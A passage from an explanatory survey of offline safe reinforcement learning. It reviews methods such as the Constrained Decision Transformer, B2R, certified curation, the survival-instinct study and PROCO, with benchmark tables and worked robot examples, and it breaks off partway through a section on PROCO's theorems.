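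When the trained robot runs, the user chooses the starting targets, and the robot updates them after every step:

next reward target = reward target − reward received

next cost target = cost target − cost incurred

The user can therefore change the cost limit without retraining, but the robot must measure its reward and cost as it runs.

Liu and colleagues tested CDT on five BulletSafetyGym tasks with a cost limit of 10. Reward is on a scale of 0 to 100.

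| Method | Average reward | Average normalised cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 |
| Cloning safe runs | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 |
| CPQ | 75.9 | 2.84 | 3 |
| COptiDICE | 50.7 | 2.96 | 2 |
| BCQ-Lag | 79.5 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost target | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 |

The last row shows that a cost target alone does not make the policy safe. CDT differs from that baseline in two main ways. First, it outputs a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. When Liu and colleagues removed this feature, the average cost rose to 4.55, mostly because of one task where it reached 17.53. They suspect that a single-action policy that wrongly favours an unsafe action takes it every time, while a random policy sometimes picks a safer one. The second difference concerns targets that the robot cannot meet.

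### Requests that no stored run has met

Distribution shift reappears when the user asks for a pair of targets that no stored run achieved. Suppose the best stored run with at most 10 violations collected 60 units of dirt, and the user asks for 80 units with at most 10 violations. The network then has to extrapolate. It might collect 80 units with 20 violations or 60 units with 10, and nothing in its training determines which.

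CDT deals with this by adding artificial examples to the data. It randomly draws pairs of reward and cost targets that can't both be met. For each pair, it finds the highest-reward run that stays within the cost target and adds a copy with the same states and actions but with its targets raised to match the pair. If the pair is 80 units of reward and 10 violations, and the run collected 60 units with 8 violations, every reward target in the copy rises by 20 and every cost target by 2. The network thus learns to give up reward when it can't meet both targets.

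Without these examples, CDT exceeded the limit on all five tasks, with an average cost of 1.54. Its cost also rose as the user asked for more reward, until it passed the limit, while the full version stayed safe.

The relabelling depends on the best safe run being genuine. A run that was safe by luck, or has the wrong cost label, could become the example for many impossible requests. Liu and colleagues therefore falsely labelled up to 2% of the runs in a drone task as safe and highly rewarded, then tested two safeguards. With 2% false labels, spreading the requests over several good runs kept the cost at 0.86, while discarding runs with unusual combinations of reward and cost let it rise to 1.32.

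Relabelling also covers only the combinations it generates. If the robot has a budget of 10 and commits an eleventh violation, its remaining budget is −1. Costs are never negative, so no training example has a negative budget, and the network receives an unfamiliar input when the run is already going badly.

In a much larger test, the cost CDT incurred often did not depend on its cost target. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, trained CDT on 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and then varied the target. The table shows the resulting cost on six of the tasks.

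| Task | Cost limit | Target 5 | Target 10 | Target equal to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 40.9 | 38.8 | 37.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 30.3 | 34.1 | 35.7 |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 100.4 | 101.0 | 101.2 |
| CarButton2 | 25 | 114.9 | 103.8 | 112.9 |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 32.2 |
| Swimmer | 20 | 6.9 | 11.4 | 21.5 |

On Swimmer and PointCircle2, a lower target produced a lower cost, but on all eight Goal and Button tasks, CDT exceeded the limit at every target. Haroon and Fleming conclude that CDT had learned a trade-off between reward and cost that those datasets do not contain. The data did include low-cost runs, since cloning only the safe runs gave a safe policy on seven of the eight tasks. But on CarGoal1 the safe clone earned a reward of about 10, while CDT earned about 25, so the data probably lacked runs that combined a low cost with a reward that high.

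Imitation also limits how good the policy can become. Suppose one run crosses the hall safely but then gets stuck, while another bumps into a wall in the hall and then cleans the living room perfectly. The best policy would combine the first run's start with the second run's finish. Wang and Zhou (2025) note in *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-based Constraints* that CDT often lacks the ability of Q-learning methods such as BCQ to stitch runs together in this way.

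### Boundary-to-Region

CDT treats the cost target much like the reward target, as a number to match. If the user sets a cost limit of 10, CDT imitates runs that cost about 10, although a run that cost 2 would also satisfy the limit. The data may contain few runs near the limit, and small errors there lead to violations.

Boundary-to-Region (B2R), the method of Su and colleagues, uses every run within the budget as an example of how to meet it. It first removes the runs that exceed the limit κ. It then shifts the cost targets of each remaining run by a constant, so that they all start at κ:

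new cost target = old cost target + (κ − total cost of the run)

With a limit of 10, the cost targets for a run with 4 violations originally fall from 4 to 0. After the shift, they fall from 10 to 6, and those for a run with 9 violations fall from 10 to 1. Both runs now train the network to act under a limit of 10, and the targets still drop by one at each violation, as they will in use. Only the reward targets still indicate which of these runs the network should favour.

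Su and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a simple driving task. The car earns more reward at higher speeds but incurs a cost above a speed of 10. A policy trained only on runs at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit. B2R, which also learned from slower runs, kept a safety margin.

B2R is less flexible in return, because the limit κ determines both which runs it keeps and how it shifts their targets, so a stricter limit would require filtering and training again. The filter also removes any useful behaviour in the unsafe runs, as ordinary safe cloning does.

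### Adding critics to sequence models

Hu and colleagues try to recover that useful behaviour. Their 2026 method, QPT, keeps the unsafe runs and adds reward and cost critics to a CDT-style transformer. It trains the transformer with this loss:

loss = imitation error − α₁ × estimated reward + α₂ × estimated cost

The estimates are for the actions the transformer predicts, so training moves those actions towards higher reward and lower cost. The imitation error keeps them close to the logged actions. Hu and colleagues set α₁ and α₂ by dividing by the average size of each critic's estimates, so neither term dominates just because its numbers are larger.

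When the policy runs, the cost critic also rejects candidate actions that would exceed the limit, and the reward critic picks the best of the rest. This reduces the need to find good reward and cost targets by trial and error. But the critics bring back extrapolation error, which pure imitation avoids, because their training targets include an estimate for an action that the policy chose. QPT did well on DSRL, so the critics evidently helped there, but those datasets contain plenty of violations to learn from.

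Other recent models extend the approach to several constraints. *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer* addresses data from many tasks with different constraints and criticises earlier models for relying on reward targets that people set by rules of thumb. *CORMA* (2026) replaces the transformer with Mamba, another type of sequence model.

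### Sorting runs and generating new ones

Another approach improves the dataset before or during imitation. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) divides the log into desirable runs, which are safe and earn high rewards, and undesirable runs, which are unsafe or earn little. It trains the policy to make the desirable runs more likely and the undesirable ones less likely. The policy can therefore learn what to avoid from unsafe runs, which it cannot do with safe cloning.

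However, the labels apply to whole runs, so it is hard to tell which steps caused a failure. If a robot drives perfectly for 900 steps and then hits a wall, the whole run may count as undesirable, including the good steps. The method has to rely on similar steps in desirable runs to offset this.

OASIS generates new runs when the log has too few good ones. It trains a diffusion model on the stored data and uses the model to synthesise data with low cost and high reward. Su and colleagues describe this as reshaping the dataset, which an ordinary offline learner can then train on.

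Generated data can be wrong in ways that recorded data cannot. If the log contains few emergency stops, a generated run might show a car stopping in 9 m when it needs 14.1 m. A policy that copies this run will brake too late. The costs can be wrong too, because a model must predict them for events that never happened. If the model predicted zero cost for a generated collision, the policy would be trained to treat that collision as safe driving.

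Targeting both low cost and high reward makes such errors more likely, because the generator has to extrapolate if no stored run combined the two. CDT does poorly on impossible targets for the same reason. Methods that keep a policy close to its data don't prevent these errors, because the errors are now part of the data.

### Certified curation

All these methods need a cost label for every step, or at least for every run. Haroon and Fleming address the case where nobody can write down a reliable cost function, but people can judge which of two short clips looks safer. Their method selects whole runs from the log, tests whether the selection is clean enough, and trains a policy to imitate it.

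It begins with 1,000 pairs of 30-step segments per task, each with a label for the safer segment. From these labels, a neural network learns a safety value V(s) for each state. It models the probability that people prefer segment A to segment B as:

P(A is safer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[sum of V over A − sum of V over B]))

If the sums are 5 and 3, the probability is 88%. A run's score is the average of V over all its states, and the method keeps the runs with the highest scores.

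Haroon and Fleming score whole runs because weighting single steps often failed, even with the benchmark's exact costs in place of V. On HalfCheetah and Ant, policies trained on steps weighted by their exact costs had costs of 235 and 169, against a limit of 20. Weighting single steps worked on PointGoal1 with some settings, earning more reward than selecting whole runs but at nearly twice the cost.

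A simple example shows the difference between weighting actions and selecting whole runs. A robot moves along a corridor and chooses a safe or risky action at every step. In 20% of the logged runs, it always acts safely. In the others, it acts safely 70% of the time. Overall, 76% of the logged actions are safe, so a clone of all the data has only a 0.4% chance of taking 20 safe steps in a row. Giving safe actions 20 times the weight of risky ones raises the chance of safety at each step to 98.4%. At that rate, 73% of 20-step runs are fully safe, but practically no 1,000-step runs are. Cloning only the fully safe runs makes every step safe. Haroon and Fleming prove that the weight needed in this corridor grows in proportion to its length, while selection works as long as the data contain some fully safe runs.

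### Testing the selection

The preference labels only rank runs, so we cannot tell from them how many of the selected runs exceed the cost limit. The method therefore draws 200 runs at random from the whole log, and someone labels each one as within the limit or over it. Haroon and Fleming aim for a selection in which at most α = 25% of the runs are unsafe, and accept an error probability of δ = 10%.

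The method first tests the top 15% of runs by score. Suppose the log has 2,000 runs, so this selection has 300, and 30 of the 200 labelled runs happen to be among them. If the selection missed the target, it would contain at least 76 unsafe runs. The test calculates how likely it is that a random 30 of the 300 would include so few unsafe ones:

| Unsafe runs among the 30 | Probability of so few if 76 of the 300 are unsafe | Result |
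|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | Pass |
| 4 | 8.0% | Pass |
| 5 | 17.7% | Fail |

These probabilities come from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing from a finite group without putting anything back. They are exact and require no assumptions about the robot, the environment or the quality of V. The sample must be much cleaner than the target to pass, since 4 out of 30 is only 13%.

If the top 15% passes, the method tests the top 20%, then 25%, and so on up to 70%. It stops at the first failure and certifies the last selection that passed. If the top 15% fails, it falls back on a cautious selection and reports it as uncertified.

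Because the order is fixed in advance, the method can run many tests without making each one stricter. It can issue a false certificate only if it passes a selection that misses the target. To do that, it must pass the first such selection in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ.

### The guarantee about the data

Haroon and Fleming prove that:

P(the method issues a certificate and more than α of the selected runs are unsafe) ≤ δ

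The probability is over the random choice of runs to label. With the settings above, the method has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe. The guarantee holds even if the preference labels are poor, because V only determines which selections the method tests. The guarantee requires the 200 run labels to be correct.

The guarantee allows wrong certificates in up to 10% of random draws, so it does not ensure that 90% of the certificates issued are right. If the method certifies a task in only 5% of draws, all those certificates could be wrong without violating the guarantee. This happened on PointGoal2 when Haroon and Fleming repeated the draw 2,000 times for each trained scorer. On Walker2d, about half the draws led to a certificate, and almost none of those certificates were wrong. A certificate is therefore most trustworthy on tasks where the method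 often issues one, and the same 200 labels give a rough estimate of how often it does.

Across these repeated draws, the highest rate of false certificates in any setting was 7.8%, within the 10% bound. In the main experiment, the method certified only four of the 15 tasks. More labels would help on some of the others, but not on any task where every selection the method can form is more than 25% unsafe. Haroon and Fleming estimate that PointGoal1 needs about 140 labels for an even chance of certification and CarGoal2 about 1,060.

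### What happened to the policies

The certificate does not apply directly to the policy, so Haroon and Fleming measured the policy's cost separately. The cost limits were 20 for speed tasks and 25 for navigation tasks.

| Method | Safety information used | Tasks within the limit (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Certified curation | 1,000 segment comparisons, 200 run labels | 12 |
| Cloning safe runs | A label for every run | 12 |
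| Cloning runs chosen by a classifier | 200 run labels | 11 |
| CDT | The cost of every step | 5 (7 with the best target for each task) |
| CPQ | The cost of every step | 4 |
| COptiDICE | The cost of every step | 2 |

The count of 12 for certified curation includes eight tasks on which the method issued no certificate. The classifier did nearly as well without any comparisons, so comparisons add little to safety here. They help mainly by leaving all 200 run labels available for the test.

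Clean data were not enough to produce a safe policy on Swimmer. Only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the policy had an average cost of 58.9, nearly three times the limit. Cloning only safe runs still gave a cost of 36.8. In any behaviour cloning, small errors can add up over a run.

A theoretical link between the data and the policy does exist, but it is too loose to use:

policy cost ≤ expected cost of the behaviour in the selection + 2T² × c_max × ε

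Here T is the number of steps, c_max is the highest cost per step and ε is the average cloning error. With 1,000 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and an error of 0.001, the last term is 2,000, although no run can cost more than 1,000.

A useful guarantee about the policy therefore requires running it. Haroon and Fleming ran each trained policy for 2,000 new episodes and calculated an upper bound on its expected cost. The bound was within the limit for all five training runs on ten of the 15 tasks. This is stronger evidence of safety than the certificate, but getting it means accepting the risk of running those episodes. A policy with a low average cost can also exceed the limit in many episodes. From a smaller set of runs, pooled across tasks, they estimated that no more than 22.4% of episodes would exceed the limit, compared with 62.7% for a policy that cloned all the data.

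The safer policies often earned much less reward. On CarGoal1, certified curation earned 8.5, compared with 15.6 for cloning all the data. On a drone task from BulletSafetyGym, its cost was zero but its reward fell from 383 to 42, so the drone was safe mainly because it did very little of the task.

Other learners can also use the certified data. Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on certified selections from the four tasks, and all 36 training runs produced a safe policy. On CarGoal1, CDT's cost fell from 36.9 to 6.8, but its reward also fell, from 26.1 to 7.5. When they allowed up to 40% of the runs in a selection to be unsafe, CDT was safe on only 14 of 24 selections, while plain cloning was safe on 22. Cloning averages over the whole selection, whereas CDT aims for high rewards, which unsafe runs are more likely to have.

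Haroon and Fleming generated all the labels from the benchmark's own costs, so the method has not been tested with labels from human judges. In simulations, mislabeling up to 30% of the comparisons made the selections less clean, but the rate of false certificates stayed at or below 10%. Errors in the 200 run labels would be more serious, because the test assumes those labels are correct.

The certificate is also least informative when no stored run contains a violation. No segment is then safer than another by this measure, so there is no signal for training V. Every selection would pass the test, and the certificate would be correct, because none of the labelled runs would be unsafe, but the policy could still drive down the stairs.

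## Safe-only data and wrong rewards: the survival instinct study

A cost critic can't learn where unsafe behavior begins from a log without violations. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the strongest case that such data can still be enough to learn a safe policy. In their experiments, ordinary offline algorithms without a cost critic often learned to avoid accidents, even when the rewards in the data were wrong. They attribute this to the gaps that accidents leave in the data, which a pessimistic agent learns to avoid.

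### Hopper with the wrong rewards

The one-legged robot Hopper earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls. Li and colleagues replaced the rewards in the D4RL datasets with three wrong versions: zero for every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. With the reversed reward, staying upright loses points, so an agent free to experiment would do best to fall over immediately.

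They then trained ATAC, an actor-critic algorithm whose critic rates the policy's actions, relative to the logged actions, as low as the data allow. The table shows the average number of steps the robot stayed upright.

| Hopper data | Data collectors | Cloning | ATAC, true reward | ATAC, zero | ATAC, random | ATAC, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 22 | 93 | 79 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
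| Partly trained policy | 457 | 541 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Replay buffer | 197 | 345 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |

With every wrong reward, ATAC kept the robot upright much longer than the policies that had collected the data. On the data from a partly trained policy, it also scored 92 to 94 on D4RL's scale, where an expert scores 100. ATAC scored 85 with the true reward, and cloning scored 53.

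Before training with the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the steps in which the robot fell. Otherwise, an agent could have fallen and still stayed within the data. When they deleted the falls but kept the true reward, ATAC's runs on the random data lengthened from 79 steps to 567. Much of the wrong rewards' apparent advantage on that dataset therefore came from removing the falls.

The agents also had some indirect help from the true reward, because Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each algorithm and dataset and used the true score to choose among them.

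### How a cut-off run becomes a warning

A small grid world shows the mechanism. The agent must reach a key, which earns it 1 point, and avoid lava, which loses it 1. The log contains 100 identical runs that reach the key and 400 identical runs that touch the lava. A run ends as soon as the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there until the run ends.

The cloned policy follows the most common route, which leads into the lava. Li and colleagues compared cloning with PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm that stores its values in a table. PEVI works backwards from the last step and gives a very low value to any situation where the log records no next action. The lava gets a very low value because every run that reached it ended there.

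Suppose this low value is −10. Ignoring any smaller rewards along the way, the two routes are worth:

| Reward in the data | Route to the lava | Route to the key |
|---|---|---|
| True | −1 − 10 = −11 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Reversed | 1 − 10 = −9 | −1 |

The route to the key is better in every row. In the experiment, PEVI achieved the best possible return with the true reward and with all three wrong ones. But the pessimism must be strong enough to outweigh the wrong reward. If the low value were only −0.5, the reversed reward would make the lava route worth 0.5, and PEVI would choose it.

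This log has what Li and colleagues call a length bias, meaning that longer runs tend to be better. It arises naturally when failures end a run early or when people intervene to prevent an accident. Hopper's logs have it too, because the robot has to stay upright to keep collecting data.

### Leaving the data as a cost

The formal result states that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem that nobody gave it. The hidden cost is 1 for a state-action pair outside the support of the data and 0 for a pair inside it:

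c_out(s, a) = 1 if d_data(s, a) = 0, otherwise 0

Writing r̃ for the reward in the data, which may be wrong, and R̃ and C_out for the discounted totals of r̃ and c_out over a run, the problem is:

maximise E[R̃(τ)] subject to E[C_out(τ)] ≤ 0

Li and colleagues use the term "survival instinct" for the resulting tendency to stay within the data. The tendency is long-term because the constraint applies to the whole run.

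The proof relies on a property of pessimistic algorithms. They perform nearly as well as any policy inside the support, even if the reward outside it is very low. One can therefore judge the learned policy by the penalised reward r̃ − λc_out, with a large λ. Let V and C be the learned policy's expected totals of r̃ and c_out, let V* be the expected reward of the best policy that never leaves the support, and let e be the learning error. Then:

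V − λC ≥ V* − e

The policy that never leaves the support pays no penalty, so λ doesn't appear on the right. Rearranging gives:

C ≤ (V − V* + e) / λ

If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, V and V* can differ by at most 200. With λ = 2,000 and a negligible error, the expected discounted number of steps outside the data is at most 0.1. This is a simplified version of the argument. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC and several other algorithms have the necessary property. One of them is PSPI, which, like ATAC, trains its critic to give low values. IQL and CQL are not among these algorithms.

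Staying within the data leads to good performance only if the policies that do so are good. Li and colleagues call data positively biased if any policy that nearly solves the constrained problem for a wrong reward also performs well on the true reward. A pessimistic agent can succeed if either the reward is right or the data have this bias. Data from a single optimal policy are the extreme case, because the only way to stay within them is to act optimally.

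### The result for safe data

If all the logged states are safe, a policy that stays within the data is safe too. The corollary has two conditions:

- The data cover only safe states.
- At least one safe policy can stay within the data.

When both hold, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, visit only safe states, whatever reward it learns from. The data can come from unsafe policies, since someone can delete the unsafe steps afterwards.

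However, deleting the unsafe steps can break the second condition. If every logged run had a violation, the remaining steps might not form a complete route from start to finish. The condition also fails if a robot vacuum's owner picked it up near the stairs in every run. No policy could then stay within the log for a whole run, so the corollary would not apply.

Suppose instead that the robot turned towards the stairs in 80% of the runs, and the owner picked it up ten steps later. In the other 20%, it turned away and cleaned until the end. Every logged state is safe, but a clone would turn towards the stairs 80% of the time, because it copies the logged actions regardless of where they lead. After ten steps it would reach a state with no logged action to copy, and no owner would be there to pick it up.

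A pessimistic agent gives that state a low value, and the Bellman target passes this value back to earlier states. With all rewards at zero, a low value of −100 and γ = 0.99, the turn towards the stairs is worth −100 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −90. Turning away is worth 0, so the agent turns away.

### Results from 16,000 agents

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and the Decision Transformer. They used 15 D4RL datasets and 15 simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. The table shows ATAC's scores on six of the D4RL datasets.

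| Data | Data collectors | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, replay buffer | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Walker2d, partly trained | 62 | 68 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| Walker2d, replay buffer | 15 | 19 | 86 | 67 | 67 | 42 |
| HalfCheetah, partly trained | 41 | 42 | 51 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
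| HalfCheetah, partly trained and expert | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

HalfCheetah is the clearest negative result. Its episodes always last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, so episode length doesn't indicate how good a run is. In most cases, training with wrong rewards scored about the same as cloning or worse. On the mixture of partly trained and expert data, ATAC scored well below cloning because slow runs stayed within the data just as well as fast ones.

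The replay buffers of Hopper and Walker2d come from many different policies, so they also contain more ways to survive. ATAC still beat the policies that collected the data, but training with the true reward now made a large difference. On the Hopper replay data, PSPI with the reversed reward learned to keep the robot upright for all 1,000 steps but did not learn the task. It scored only 31, roughly what the robot would earn by standing still.

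IQL and CQL did worse with wrong rewards, but the rewards were not always the cause. On Walker2d data from a partly trained policy, CQL's score fell from 81 to 2 when the rewards were zero. It also fell to 2 when Li and colleagues kept the true reward and only deleted the falls from the data. IQL's score fell from 78 to 39 in the same test. Li and colleagues suspect that training became less stable without the signals that mark the end of a run. The choice of algorithm therefore matters a great deal for someone with accident-free logs.

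The Meta-World data contained 10 runs per task from a scripted controller and 100 from a noisy version of it. When inserting a peg, ATAC succeeded in 83% to 92% of trials with wrong rewards, compared with 82% for the true reward and 58% for cloning. When opening a drawer, ATAC succeeded in only 35% to 69% of trials with wrong rewards, while cloning succeeded in 88%. ATAC did worse than cloning on this task even with the true reward.

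These results also depend on how Li and colleagues recorded success. They ended each run when the robot reached its goal and marked the goal as a state where the agent could stay forever. In the original version of Meta-World, all runs last 500 steps whether they succeed or fail, and Li and colleagues note that such data generally have no positive bias.

### Later tests of wrong rewards

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) had independently reported that the reward has little effect on many offline benchmarks. It found that a correct reward is necessary when the data is highly varied or comes from several tasks.

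In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) repeated the test of zero, random and reversed rewards on new data. They wanted a benchmark on which learning the right reward would matter, so they used the replay buffers of agents that were still learning eight Meta-World tasks. IQL succeeded in 86% of trials on average with the true reward, 10% with zero rewards, 9% with random ones and 0.3% with reversed ones.

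This result supports the prediction that wrong rewards fail on varied data. It is weaker evidence against the survival instinct itself, because Choi and colleagues tested only IQL, which has no explicit pessimism. How ATAC or PSPI would perform on the same data is still unknown.

### The safety test

To test the corollary on safe data, Li and colleagues used 16 Safety-Gymnasium datasets from DSRL, covering the Point and Car robots in the Button, Circle, Goal and Push tasks. They deleted every step with a non-zero cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the remaining steps with the true reward. Neither algorithm received cost labels or a cost limit.

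The table compares them with the best method for each task in the original DSRL tests, excluding cloning. Those methods used the full data, including the costs. Costs are normalised, and each figure is an average over four tasks.

| Tasks | ATAC: reward | Cost | PSPI: reward | Cost | Best DSRL method: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.03 | 1.12 | 0.16 | 1.51 |
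| Circle | 0.58 | 4.68 | 0.54 | 4.29 | 0.62 | 1.50 |
| Goal | 0.47 | 1.31 | 0.42 | 1.32 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Push | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

ATAC was safe on nine of the 16 tasks, PSPI on six, and the best DSRL method on seven. This is a good result for ATAC and PSPI, which are general-purpose algorithms and were trained on less data and without cost information.

ATAC and PSPI both failed on all four Circle tasks, each with a cost of about 6 on CarCircle2. Li and colleagues suspect that a safe policy is hard to learn from these datasets, since other methods also struggled with them. But the Constrained Decision Transformer, which used the cost labels, met the cost limit on PointCircle1 with a cost of 0.69, compared with 2.79 for ATAC and 2.39 for PSPI.

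The threshold for "safe" is also lenient. A normalised cost of 1 corresponds to a total cost of 34.29 per episode, the harmonic mean of DSRL's three limits of 20, 40 and 80. The lowest normalised cost either algorithm achieved on any task was 0.51, or about 17 violations per episode. The training data contained no violations, and the corollary predicts that the policy will almost never leave the safe states. Both algorithms failed by that standard on all 16 tasks.

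The theory does not rule out this failure, because it assumes enough data and enough pessimism and ignores the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data. A neural network may also produce similar outputs for positions just inside and just outside a hazard. Li and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and suggest that better filtering might improve them. Xue and colleagues later found much higher costs with other offline methods on safe-only data, although they did not test ATAC or PSPI.

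### When broader data hurt

The Hopper results suggest that the benefit of varied offline data depends on the reward, although researchers usually want the data to be as varied as possible. With the true reward, ATAC scored 102 on the varied replay data and 85 on the data from a single partly trained policy. With the reversed reward, it scored 48 on the replay data and 92 on the single-policy data. Varied data let an agent find better policies, but they also give it more ways to follow a wrong reward.

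*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found a similar dependence in scheduling, where the aim is to finish a set of jobs as early as possible. Learning from random schedules worked better than learning from narrower data when the reward matched that aim and every stored schedule was complete. When either condition failed, the advantage shrank or reversed.

This is a safety argument for keeping logs narrow when nobody can write down a reliable reward. Li and colleagues suggest choosing or filtering data so that a policy that stays within the data behaves as desired. They see this as especially useful where collecting examples of failure would be unethical, such as when patients would be harmed.

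They also propose a measure of how much the data help:

estimated bias = best return / (best return − lowest return with a wrong reward)

Using D4RL scores in place of returns, with 100 as the best score, the measure is about 12 for ATAC on Hopper with data from a partly trained policy and 1.7 on HalfCheetah with mixed data. Calculating it requires running the trained policies to find their true returns, so a log alone isn't enough.

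The same tendency can preserve harmful behaviour. If the owner always kept the vacuum cleaner out of one bedroom, a pessimistic agent will avoid that room even if its new reward favours cleaning it. Li and colleagues warn that offline learning can reproduce racial or gender bias in the same way, and that changing the rewards cannot easily correct it. They urge dataset publishers to document how they collected and cleaned the data, so that others can judge whether to train on it.

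## When safe-only data produce unsafe policies: PROCO

The survival instinct depends on the learner giving a low value to whatever lies beyond the end of a cut-off run. Most safe offline methods instead learn about danger from recorded costs. Keswani and colleagues, for example, define their problem with a dataset that contains both safe and unsafe runs. When Xue and colleagues removed the unsafe data, several such methods learned clearly unsafe policies. Their method, PROCO (proactive cost generation), adds a description of danger from outside the data.

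### The last safe state

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner drives towards the stairs at full speed until its owner grabs it at the last moment. Xue and colleagues call the last logged state safe but infeasible. The log contains no fall, so a cost critic trained on it estimates no higher cost for this state than for one in the middle of the room. If the landing is the dirtiest place in the flat, the reward critic assigns a high value to driving there, and no higher cost estimate offsets it.

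FISOR likewise treats every state in such a log as feasible, so it simply maximises reward.

CAPS, the method from *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fails at a different point. Its simplest version filters the proposals of two policies, one trained for high reward and one for low cost. An action passes if:

cost so far + estimated future cost ≤ limit

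If neither action passes, CAPS takes the one with the lower estimated cost. In a log without violations, every cost is zero, so if the cost estimates fit the data accurately, both actions pass and CAPS picks the one with the higher estimated reward. The low-cost policy offers no protection either. When CAPS is built on IQL, it trains that policy by cloning the logged actions, with more weight on those that reduce cost. No action in this log reduces cost, so the result is an ordinary clone.

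CAPS has a safety guarantee, but it assumes an exact cost critic. At step t of a run of T steps, the expected remaining cost is then at most:

max(lowest achievable cost, remaining budget) + (T − t)ε

Here ε measures how much the lowest achievable cost can vary between the possible outcomes of a single action, so it is zero in a deterministic environment. A critic that assigns zero cost to driving towards the stairs violates the assumption.

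Even with violations in the data, CAPS was safe on fewer tasks when the limits were tighter. It was safe on 33 of the 38 DSRL tasks with limits of 40 for Safety-Gymnasium and 20 for the other simulators, but on only 18 with limits of 10 and 5, respectively.

### Seventeen tasks without violations

Xue and colleagues used 12 navigation tasks with the Point and Car robots and five speed-limit tasks. A normalised cost of up to 1, or a total of 10 per episode, counts as safe.

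| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Safe tasks (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.57 | 7.84 | 1 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
| CCAC | 0.08 | 12.55 | 3 |

FISOR was safe on all 26 tasks in its original tests, where the data included violations. When trained on data without violations, it did much worse than plain behaviour cloning, which copies the safe behaviour in the data.

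CCAC, Guo and colleagues' method, which overestimates costs outside the data, had the highest average cost, mostly because its cost on HalfCheetah was 97. On the three tasks where it was safe, its rewards were 0.00, −1.01 and −1.51, so it did no better than the worst logged run.

### From a verbal rule to a cost function

PROCO starts with a sentence such as "If you are within 0.3 meters of hazard, it is unsafe." A language model receives this rule, a description of the numbers in the robot's observation, and an instruction to err on the side of caution. It then writes a short program that labels any state as safe or unsafe.

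PROCO checks that the program flags all 100 unsafe samples that Xue and colleagues held out for each task, and between 10% and 30% of the safe data. If the program fails either check, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times. If no version passes, PROCO uses the one that came closest.

In one of the Push tasks, the robot must stay away from hazards and pillars. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote three versions of the program:

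| Version | Unsafe distance from a hazard | Unsafe distance from a pillar | Safe data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | Accepted |

In Walker2d, where the speed limit is 2.3415, the unsafe samples exposed a different problem that the verbal rule alone would not have revealed. The observation contains the robot's speed at the end of a step, but the robot may have gone faster during the step. A program with a 5% safety margin caught 98 of the 100 violations, and one with a 10% margin caught 99. The language model then raised the margin to 15%.

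### Simulating the missing violations

PROCO also learns a model of how the robot moves. It trains seven neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and keeps the five that predict held-out data best. It then draws 50,000 stored states and simulates one step from each, using the current policy's action with added noise. It repeats this ten times and keeps only the steps that end in a violation, meaning that at least one of the five predicted next states is unsafe according to the program.

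These steps train FISOR's feasibility critic, with one change to its update:

Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), highest V_h(s′) among the predictions}

Positive values of h and V_h indicate danger. Suppose four networks predict a next state with a value of −1, and the fifth predicts one with a value of 2. PROCO uses the 2 rather than the average of −0.4, which would make the action look feasible. With h(s) = −1 and γ = 0.99, the action gets a value of 1.97 and counts as infeasible. For stored steps, PROCO uses the recorded next state.

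A simulated step can reveal danger one step ahead, and updates on the stored steps carry that information back to earlier states. If the critic learns that the robot cannot avoid the stairs from its last stored state, the update also raises the value of the state before it.

The strict program keeps the simulation short. A robot vacuum cleaner that moves 3 cm per step needs four steps to cross the edge of the stairs from 10 cm away. If the program marks everything within 8 cm of the edge as unsafe, the robot reaches an unsafe state in one step. But a fixed distance ignores speed, so the program also marks a slow robot 7 cm from the edge as unsafe, even though it could easily stop.

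PROCO also uses the program to relabel the stored data. The policy and the reward critic still learn only from stored steps, so errors in the simulated steps cannot directly affect the reward estimates.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem needs two assumptions:

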